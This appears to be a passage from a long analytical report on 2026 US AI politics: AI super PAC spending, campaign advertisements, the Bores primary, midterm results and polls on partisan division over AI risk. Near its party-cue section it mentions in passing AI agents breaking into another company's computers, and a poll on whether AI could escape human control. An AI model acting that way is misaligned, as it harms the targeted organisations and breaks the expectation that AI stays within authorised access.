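Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network opposing strict AI rules, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides the states' AI laws. It copied the strategy of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

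*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, used election filings to trace Leading the Future's $125 million to a few donors: Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The network's main committee had paid out about $52 million, mostly to two other groups. It gave $20 million to Think Big, which appeals to Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which appeals to Republicans. By June the network had taken sides in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

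Innovation Council Action is more closely tied to President Trump. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the group's directors include executives at David Sacks's venture capital firm and an apparent political consultant who "oversees" Vice President Vance's relationships with donors. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* describes what appears to be the group's plan to support pro-Trump candidates. The $100 million is a planned budget, not a record of spending, and voters cannot tell who would be paying because the group need not name its donors. The directors' jobs don't prove that Sacks controls the group. But Sacks has accused Anthropic of bending policy to its own benefit, so his firm's links to the group are at least as relevant as the ties he complains about.

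The Public First network, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. The nonprofit Public First Action has received $40 million from Anthropic and funds three super PACs. According to Koltai, it gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and $1 million to Public First PAC, which works with both parties and passed most of its money to Jobs and Democracy. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million personally.

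The safety side also has dark money, because Public First Action does not have to name its donors, although Anthropic announced its own gifts. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, yet Public First Action gave its super PACs about $24 million. Both can be true if other donors gave enough or if the condition did not cover every gift. Even a restricted gift helps a campaign indirectly, because $20 million for lobbying frees $20 million of someone else's money for advertisements.

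Two more groups oppose the AI industry from the left. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from teachers' unions and AI company employees, and Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. According to Gage, they want to make it politically damaging to accept the industry's money and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. If they succeed, AI regulation will become a partisan issue, just as it will if Republicans keep calling it "woke".

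Together, the groups that want more AI regulation outspent those that want less. Gage, the executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, cites a tracker that counted $72.3 million in spending for and against federal candidates by 6 November. Super PACs calling for safeguards spent $44.4 million of this, and those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

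These figures strengthen the regulatory capture argument against Anthropic. It gave $40 million to a group campaigning for particular rules, so people can reasonably ask how it would profit from them. The same question applies to Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, who would benefit from lighter rules. Safety advocates who describe the fight as a poor movement against a rich industry also need to explain why their side spent more on candidates, much of it with an AI company's backing.

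Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace. In May the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission were improperly hiding whom they paid. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the allegation that each had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two companies that were registered in Delaware on the same day and used mail centres as their addresses. By late October the amount had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The complaint is only an accusation, but the filings named mostly the two intermediaries, so when Leading the Future blamed a vendor for using the fake news site Acutus, outsiders could not check its account against a list of the firms doing the work.

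### Campaign advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai used Google's public archive of political advertisements to study more than 300 online video campaigns that promoted or attacked candidates, and traced the buyers' money through election filings. Leading the Future paid for ads by both Think Big and American Mission. Think Big told voters in Utah they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior".

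Public First did much the same. In Texas, its Republican arm supported Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm supported Colin Allred. Its advertisements were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI, and Koltai found that the two networks' advertisements often did not.

A group that cares about one issue can honestly and reasonably back candidates in both parties who agree with it, and each of these advertisements may have been accurate about its candidate. But a viewer who sees a message from Think Big or Defending Our Values has no reason to suspect that the sponsor is interested in AI law, while the candidate knows it is. The advertisements can therefore make a future member of Congress grateful to one side of the AI debate without raising the issue with voters.

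These advertisements did not mention AI, so they gave voters no indication of where either party stood on the issue. Leading the Future used its spending to seek allies on AI in both parties, even as anonymous accounts that reporters traced to people in its network mocked "doomers".

Some groups did mention AI in their advertisements. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with the industry, ran a pro-AI advertisement that accused Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and similar politicians of wanting to control the technology for their own ends, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. This is a plain party cue, since it names two politicians whom Republican viewers dislike and gives no information about any rule. By contrast, some advertisements from Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy arm, present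 the group as a champion of proactive AI regulation, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. The group presumably thinks that regulation is popular.

### Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety requirements for the most advanced AI developers. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, Leading the Future made him its main target. *The Influence Machine*, a blog post, repeats a claim that the network wanted above all to "make an example" of him to discourage other politicians from supporting AI safety. The claim comes from an analysis on a web forum, so it is weak evidence of the network's intent. Bores himself warned before the vote that the attacks would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress, according to Newsday (2026).

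Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from all groups backing him at about $19 million. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure for the two main networks, $21.3 million, which was 42% of their primary spending nationwide. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* cites a database that ranks the race as the second most expensive House primary on record.

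Bores lost on 23 June to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, by 35.0% to 39.1% in a late count reported by AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its main target, but Lasher was also the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher. If that money is added to Leading the Future's, the two sides spent nearly equal amounts, about $18 million and $19 million.

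The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks had backfired, because Bores gained support after they began. The attacks did make him better known. But his allies were also spending heavily on advertisements that praised him, and little-known candidates usually gain support as voters hear more about them.

Bores's four-point loss doesn't show whether the attacks hurt or helped him. If they took five percentage points from him, he would have had 40% without them and might have won, but if they gave him five points, he would have had only 30% without them. Measuring their effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the attacks, and a single election result doesn't provide that comparison.

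Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Bores lost, but he told The Intercept, as Bot Mutiny reports, that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

What the industry gained is also unclear, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and Fortune reports that he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Yet most of the AI money was not aimed at him. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to help replace one supporter of AI regulation with another. That makes more sense if its goal was to frighten other politicians than if it was to keep supporters of regulation out of Congress.

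The evidence on whether the spending frightened politicians away from supporting AI safety is mostly hearsay in Washington. *The Influence Machine* repeats claims that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions. In *The Flood*, an essay on political spending by AI safety donors, Leicht writes that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand on AI. But Leicht blames the spending by both sides, since a politician who expects millions of dollars in advertisements from one network or the other may prefer to keep quiet. If Leicht is right, the safety groups' $19 million helped cause the silence they feared Leading the Future's $8 million would cause. Axios, by contrast, did not interpret the result as a sign that future candidates would retreat from AI safety.

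### The advertisements against Lori Trahan

Safety groups have also used advertising to punish a politician trying to pass safety rules. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, presented the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. As Leicht describes it, the draft would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, made those rules easier to enforce, and strengthened and funded CAISI, the federal testing centre. In return for the industry, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development.

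Several prominent safety groups rejected the bargain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety rules and focused on preemption, which they linked to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

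Part of the campaign was fair, since the draft did contain preemption and a voter could reasonably ask which state protections would disappear and whether anything would replace them. The advertisements also attacked a proposal, whereas much of the campaign against METR concerned its employees' friends and beliefs. But the group left out the other half of the trade, stronger federal oversight of the most dangerous systems, which a safety organisation would normally want. Someone who saw only the vigil would not have known that Trahan was proposing it. The suggested link between a preemption clause and a school shooting is also very indirect. Advocates who complain about fear-mongering by Leading the Future should be uncomfortable with this campaign.

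Leicht liked the draft but gives a fair account of why the coalition opposed it. Its members thought Congress would probably offer a better deal later, because public concern was growing and states were passing more laws. Accepting a weak deal would waste that advantage. They also depended on the allies who had helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. These included child safety groups, trade unions and right-wing populists, most of whom would never trade state laws for rules about catastrophic risk. A safety group that accepted the bargain might have lost their support.

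Another argument for caution about the draft is that a preemption clause stays in force until Congress repeals it, while an agency's budget can shrink the next year. CAISI's recent troubles show how quickly a testing centre can lose its director and stop publishing. A group that gave up state laws in exchange for a stronger CAISI would have been relying on future administrations to keep it strong.

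Leicht concedes that neither of the coalition's choices was unreasonable and that the bill would probably have failed anyway. The essay's main objection is that members of Congress who take AI risk seriously, but disagree with the coalition about copyright or state laws, have now seen what happened to Trahan and may decide it is safer to leave the subject alone. Bores had warned that Leading the Future's attacks would have the same effect. Leicht gives no example of a member whom the advertisements deterred, so this effect is plausible but unproven. The target was a Democrat, which is some evidence against the idea that safety groups only go after Republicans.

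### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. The table shows how the main AI groups did in the races that Gage and White describe. It omits the safe seats where Leading the Future backed the winner.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed three Republicans: Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) | All lost |
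| Leading the Future | Backed one Democrat: Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25th) | Won |
| Public First | Backed four Democrats: Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | All won |
| Public First | Backed five Republicans: Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th), Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Only Ricketts won |
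| Alliance for a Better Future | Backed four Republicans for the Senate: Susan Collins (Maine), Mike Rogers (Michigan), Ashley Hinson (Iowa), Roger Marshall (Kansas) | All lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) counts Graham's race as the only competitive one the network entered, while Gage counts three. Timing and definition explain part of the difference. The Montana race was still too close to call when Hashim wrote, and White records the network's $509,000 for Buckhout as primary spending.

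A candidate's party predicted the result far better than the position of the group backing the candidate. Of the 17 backed candidates in the table, all five Democrats won and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won, and Public First backed the Republican. The one Republican win, by Ricketts, is weak evidence of the effect of AI money. Public First spent $263,000 on him in his primary, but Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

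The same caution applies to the perfect records of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance. Gage counts 11 wins out of 11 between them, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten separate targets. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Many vulnerable Republicans would have lost that autumn without the groups' spending, and Gage notes that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the wave.

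Groups that want a reputation for winning can also choose races that are already decided. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives Fairshake as an example. Fairshake's spokesman pointed to victories in 86 of the 93 races it entered, about 92%. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%), where money might have changed the result. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

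A network could lose every close race and still report a 90% success rate by backing nine certain winners for each loser. White's *Election results* therefore separates competitive races, which forecasters rate as toss-ups or as only leaning towards one party, from the rest. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, so its overall record would look much better than its record in close races. Spending on safe seats doesn't show that the network can defeat a candidate, though it may earn the winners' goodwill.

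White's combined totals for crypto and AI can mislead in the other direction. The two industries' super PACs spent $250 million, and White reports that by the morning after the election, the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called. But AI groups supplied only about a third of that money, and most of the spending on losing candidates was the more than $64 million the crypto industry spent to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. The totals also combine rival AI networks. Public First opposed the Republican who lost Colorado's 8th District, and White doubts that the other AI super PACs see that result as a shared victory.

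### How much AI mattered

Shortly before the election, safety groups said AI would move votes, and industry groups replied that their rivals were preparing to take credit for a Democratic wave. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought the truth was somewhere in between. When a *New York Times*/Siena poll let voters name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. In an NBC exit poll, however, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

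The two numbers are compatible. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues major, and people are more likely to say that something matters when a pollster brings it up. The second question also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills and noise. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but none of those measures were about whether companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

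Hashim concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Center for AI Safety had reason to claim a larger effect, but its newsletter was also cautious. In *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear and that more voters cited other factors, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

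Hashim also wrote that safety super PACs "won big". This is true of the Democrats they supported, but four of the five Republicans Public First backed lost, which is a serious failure for a group that wants both parties to support AI safety. If AI did not decide many votes, the safety groups also cannot take much credit for the seats their candidates won. A more defensible claim is that Leading the Future did not earn the reputation it wanted. It had hoped that politicians would fear it as they had feared Fairshake after 2024, but it finished the year without defeating an opponent in a close general election.

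After the vote, Public First's Brad Carson said, "We showed our might," according to Gage. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. It says it is committed for several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares".

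## Whether voters have divided by party

When President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax in September 2026, leading Republicans backed him and Democrats in Congress called for action. Voters were less divided. Before that month, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI and disagreed mainly over how much the government should do about it. Some later polls showed wider gaps, but most Republicans still said AI was developing too fast.

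### Republicans used to worry more

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Each figure includes independents who lean towards that party.

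Two years earlier, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats, by 59% to 46%. Republicans' concern then fell by nine points while Democrats' rose by five. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the national figure fell only from 52% to 50%. It was back at 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center.

The change of president in January 2025 may explain part of this, since people tend to worry less about a technology when their own party oversees it. But it can't explain all of it, because Democrats' concern had already risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, under a Democratic president.

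### How to measure the gap

The party gap on a question is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican percentage. Voters are polarising if this gap grows between two dates, so measuring polarisation requires asking the same question twice, preferably with the same pollster.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked roughly 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It repeated the question in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

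| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–Mar 2026 | Jun–Jul 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 77% | 80% | +3 |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% | +5 |
| Gap | 24 points | 22 points | −2 |

Both parties moved towards regulation, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. If Democratic support had risen by eight points instead of three, the gap would have widened to 27 points. Support for AI rules can therefore grow in both parties while the gap between them widens.

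The two-point narrowing is too small to mean much. Each wave included only about 510 Republicans and 650 Democrats. If the waves were separate samples, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be roughly ten points. The true margin is somewhat smaller because more than nine in ten respondents took part in both waves. Even the overall rise, from 65% to 68%, was not statistically significant.

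Opinion on data centres changed much more. Between the same two waves, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The Trump administration was promoting data centres at the time, so Republican voters evidently don't follow their leaders on every AI issue. But as with November's ballot measures, people can oppose a data centre without having a view on whether AI is dangerous.

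### Worry, regulation and trust

Polls that treat worry about AI, support for regulation and opinions of AI safety groups as one attitude can make voters look more divided, or more united, than they are. A Republican who expects AI to do harm may still dislike federal regulators, and a Democrat who wants strict rules may never have heard of METR.

In the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative. That five-point gap was smaller than the 22-point gap on whether the government had regulated AI too little.

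An older survey of politicians found much the same pattern, with officials from both parties expecting similar effects from AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) covers 524 elected county, city and township officials surveyed in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Most expected more surveillance and misinformation, and the few party differences, such as on physical health and quality of life, were modest.

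Officials rated on a five-point scale whether various policies would benefit the country, and Democrats generally gave higher ratings. They rated rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair about 0.6 points higher than Republicans did, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The gap on a universal basic income was about 1.7 points. This larger gap suggests that much of the disagreement was the usual one over taxes and welfare. The parties did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules, which 80% of the officials supported.

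Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. The study's statistical test did not confirm that the parties had moved by different amounts, and each wave surveyed different people, so the narrowing suggests convergence in 2023 but does not firmly establish it. Three of the four authors were affiliated with GovAI, the British nonprofit that Senator Cruz later asked the Justice Department to investigate. A separate nonprofit, CivicPulse, collected the data.

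Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government to regulate AI, the reverse of 2024. That year, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By February 2026, under Trump, the shares were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Most of that reversal probably reflects which party held the presidency. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36% trusted the United States.

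Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI companies have also diverged. In 2024, about 60% of each party had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, Pew Research Center found, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. This split opened months before the campaign against effective altruism. It might make Republicans more receptive to the argument that companies can police themselves, although most still did not trust the companies.

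There is much less evidence about trust in the groups that warn about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), itself one of those groups, asked who should decide how very advanced AI develops. Americans most often chose international scientific organisations, followed in order by government regulators, independent scientific organisations and AI companies. An evaluator such as METR might benefit from that preference as long as people see it as a scientific body rather than a political one. The attacks could therefore damage evaluators' reputations without making people less worried about AI.

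The word "safety" also affects what people say they support. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans about reasons for adjusting an AI system's output. Support was strongest for accuracy and preventing harm, and weaker for correcting bias and portraying a better society. This helps explain why "woke" is a useful label for opponents. It associates tests for dangerous abilities, which resemble the popular goals, with the less popular ones.

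### Before and after the attacks

The closest before-and-after comparison for judging whether the September attacks moved Republicans uses two different pollsters' surveys, taken almost four months apart. It is weaker evidence than answers to one pollster's question from just before and just after the attacks would be. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in that poll chose "too fast" over "too slow" or "about right".

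If the two questions were equivalent, the Republican figure fell by 12 points, the Democratic figure rose by five, and the gap between them grew from five points to 22. A party cue from Trump would produce that pattern. The 12-point drop is probably too large to be sampling error alone.

But pollsters recruit people differently, and small changes in a question can affect the answers. YouGov had asked a similar question three weeks before its later poll, and 71% of all Americans said AI was moving too fast. The party figures in the later poll imply a total of about 65%. AP-NORC also found that 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, compared with YouGov's 1%. The break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls, as did Trump's posts.

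YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious" on 18–21 September, the week after the posts. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is large, but it measures only strong concern, so Republicans who think the risks are somewhat serious are grouped with those who think they are imaginary.

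A poll taken a day or two after Trump's posts found much more agreement. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in online panels whether they prioritized safety or innovation in AI, and 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety. Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 42% were not sure, although 77% approved of his performance as president. Many of those who were unsure may not have heard his views yet, so the poll may have come too early to detect the effect of his posts. "Safety" is also a broad word, and some respondents may have been thinking of children or privacy.

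The table puts the main party figures together.

| Question | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
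| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
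| AI is developing too fast | Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Attention to AI certainly rose. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, suggesting that the issue's salience, or how much it is on people's minds, grew more in one week of September than in the previous year. Salience can rise both among people who are alarmed and among people who think the alarm is a hoax.

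Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A single poll can't show growth, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports little change between March and September in the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53% in September.

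In the same poll, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. This limits how far opinion on the policy could have divided by party. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, and the 14% who opposed the standards or had no opinion were all Republicans, just over half of Republicans would still have supported the standards. The real share was almost certainly higher, because that 14% must have included some Democrats or independents.

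AP-NORC found broad agreement on goals too. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. One Republican interviewed for the article, Kelly Opp of Albuquerque, worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but said the speed "doesn't really bother me", so she would count as unworried if a poll asked only about pace.

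Neither party has won voters' confidence on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters said their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten said neither would. If the issue were fully partisan, most people would prefer their own party.

The attacks may have made some Republicans less worried about the pace of AI, and the gap between the parties on that question probably widened during 2026. There is no good evidence that the attacks turned most Republican voters against safety rules.

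### What party cues can do

The best-known experiments on party cues concern issues other than AI. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students either a generous or a strict welfare proposal. When they weren't told which party supported it, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When they were told, they followed their party almost regardless of the content, but denied that its position had influenced them. However, the participants were students, and Cohen told them explicitly where the parties stood.

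Soon after Trump first took office in 2017, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how hearing his position on a policy affected people's support for it. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so they could truthfully tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Hearing that Trump supported the liberal policy raised Republicans' support for it by about 15 percentage points on average. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most responsive.

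An effect that large would lower the share of Republicans who say AI is advancing too quickly from the 66% YouGov found to 51%, close to AP-NORC's 54%. The match may be a coincidence. Survey experiments also usually overstate a cue's effect on the public, because everyone in the experiment hears the cue, while many voters miss a president's posts or hear other Republicans disagree.

In a 2013 study, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave people strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration. People who were told that the parties were far apart and internally united followed their own party even when its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in their opinions. Those who were told that the parties were closer together and internally divided favoured the side with the stronger argument. Hatz and colleagues warned that public opinion on AI might also increasingly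 follow party cues if politicians stayed divided over specific policies.

People still respond to evidence after hearing their party's position, however. In 2023 Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand published an experiment with more than 4,500 partisans on 24 policy issues. Some participants read arguments and evidence that contradicted the position of their party's leader, either Trump or Biden. The leader's position often influenced them more than the arguments did, but it did not make the arguments noticeably less persuasive. A Republican who hears Trump call AI risk a hoax might therefore become less worried, then more worried again after reading about AI agents breaking into another company's computers.

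### The climate comparison

Climate change is the obvious precedent for a scientific warning that became a party issue. In 1997 Gallup found almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats on whether the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points, according to the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright. During those years the parties' leaders split over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and over rules that would have raised the cost of coal and oil.

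Companies and conservative think tanks spread doubt about climate science, and this is often used to explain Republican scepticism. Studies of news coverage suggest another cause as well. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that news audiences heard Democratic politicians' warnings about climate change much more often than organised sceptics' denials. Republican scepticism tended to grow after Democratic politicians became more prominent in the coverage, and an experiment supported the idea that Republicans were reacting against Democrats.

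If AI follows the same course, politicians who support AI safety could help divide voters, as could those who oppose it. Republicans who learned of Coxon's resignation through Bernie Sanders might have dismissed it simply because he was the source. Trump could then polarise the issue further just by pointing out who was on the other side.

Several differences between AI and climate change make it less likely that voters will divide by party. Republicans were the more worried party at first, so nobody can easily present concern about AI as something Democrats invented. The leaders of some of the largest AI companies have asked for a slowdown, whereas oil companies mostly resisted limits on their products. Voters of both parties can imagine losing their jobs to AI, while the early costs of climate policy fell heavily on places that produced coal and oil.

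Voters may be more likely to divide by party over AI when the concern is environmental. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* describes a 2025 poll in which Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about the environmental effects of every industry covered. The difference was smallest for AI, at 13 points. That is small by the standards of climate politics, but much larger than the party difference in general concern about AI that year. Campaigners who talk about AI mainly as an environmental problem would be choosing a subject on which the parties already disagree.

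### Populists and accelerationists

Republican voters also hear competing messages from their own side. Accelerationists such as David Sacks argue that AI rules would let China take the lead. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, who both favour stricter rules, distrust large technology companies and worry about jobs, children and the concentration of power.

The populists include governors as well as broadcasters and a few senators. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the effort. Governors have their own reason to defend state powers, so their request did not necessarily mean they feared advanced AI. But it gave Republican voters a respectable example of opposing the industry's position without joining the Democrats.

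Republican opinion is closer to the populists' position on regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 31% said about the right amount, and 9% said too much. Even if everyone in the last two groups agreed with Sacks, they would be a minority of the party's voters.

This majority may not be very stable. Some of these Republicans probably want protection for children or workers and have never thought about whether an AI system could escape human control. Many also have no firm view about who should write the rules. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 47% of Republicans chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 37% were not sure, compared with 28% of Democrats who were unsure. Republican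 leaders have not yet sent a clear and united message, and with so many people undecided, such a message could still change many voters' minds.

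## Whether the attacks changed policy

Politicians can change AI policy without waiting for voters, so the attacks could have mattered a great deal even if they didn't change public opinion. Most of the people behind them wanted lighter rules, and as of December 2026 the United States still has no federal safety law for the most advanced models. The lack of a law doesn't show that the attacks worked, because Congress fails to pass most bills and had not passed an AI safety law before the attacks began either.

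### What would count as evidence

An attack changed a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evidence is indirect and varies in strength. Timing can rule out an attack as a cause, because an attack in September 2026 cannot explain a clause that legislators deleted in 2025. It is much weaker evidence that an earlier attack caused a later decision. The case is stronger if the decision-maker was undecided beforehand, or repeated the charge when explaining the decision. The best evidence is a comparison with a similar bill or organisation that nobody attacked.

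Any change in policy could also have other causes, most obviously lobbying. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that in one quarter of 2025 Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Nvidia's spending was nearly 24 times what it had been in the same quarter a year earlier. President Trump also had his own reasons to favour fast AI development. Basu lists the race with China, a booming stock market, the construction of data centres and power plants, and technology executives competing for the president's attention, and concludes that Trump was an accelerationist from the start.

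The hardest problem in judging whether the attacks changed policy is that an attack and a policy often come from the same person. David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture while he was advising Trump on AI policy. He would presumably have given Trump the same advice if he had never posted the accusation.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

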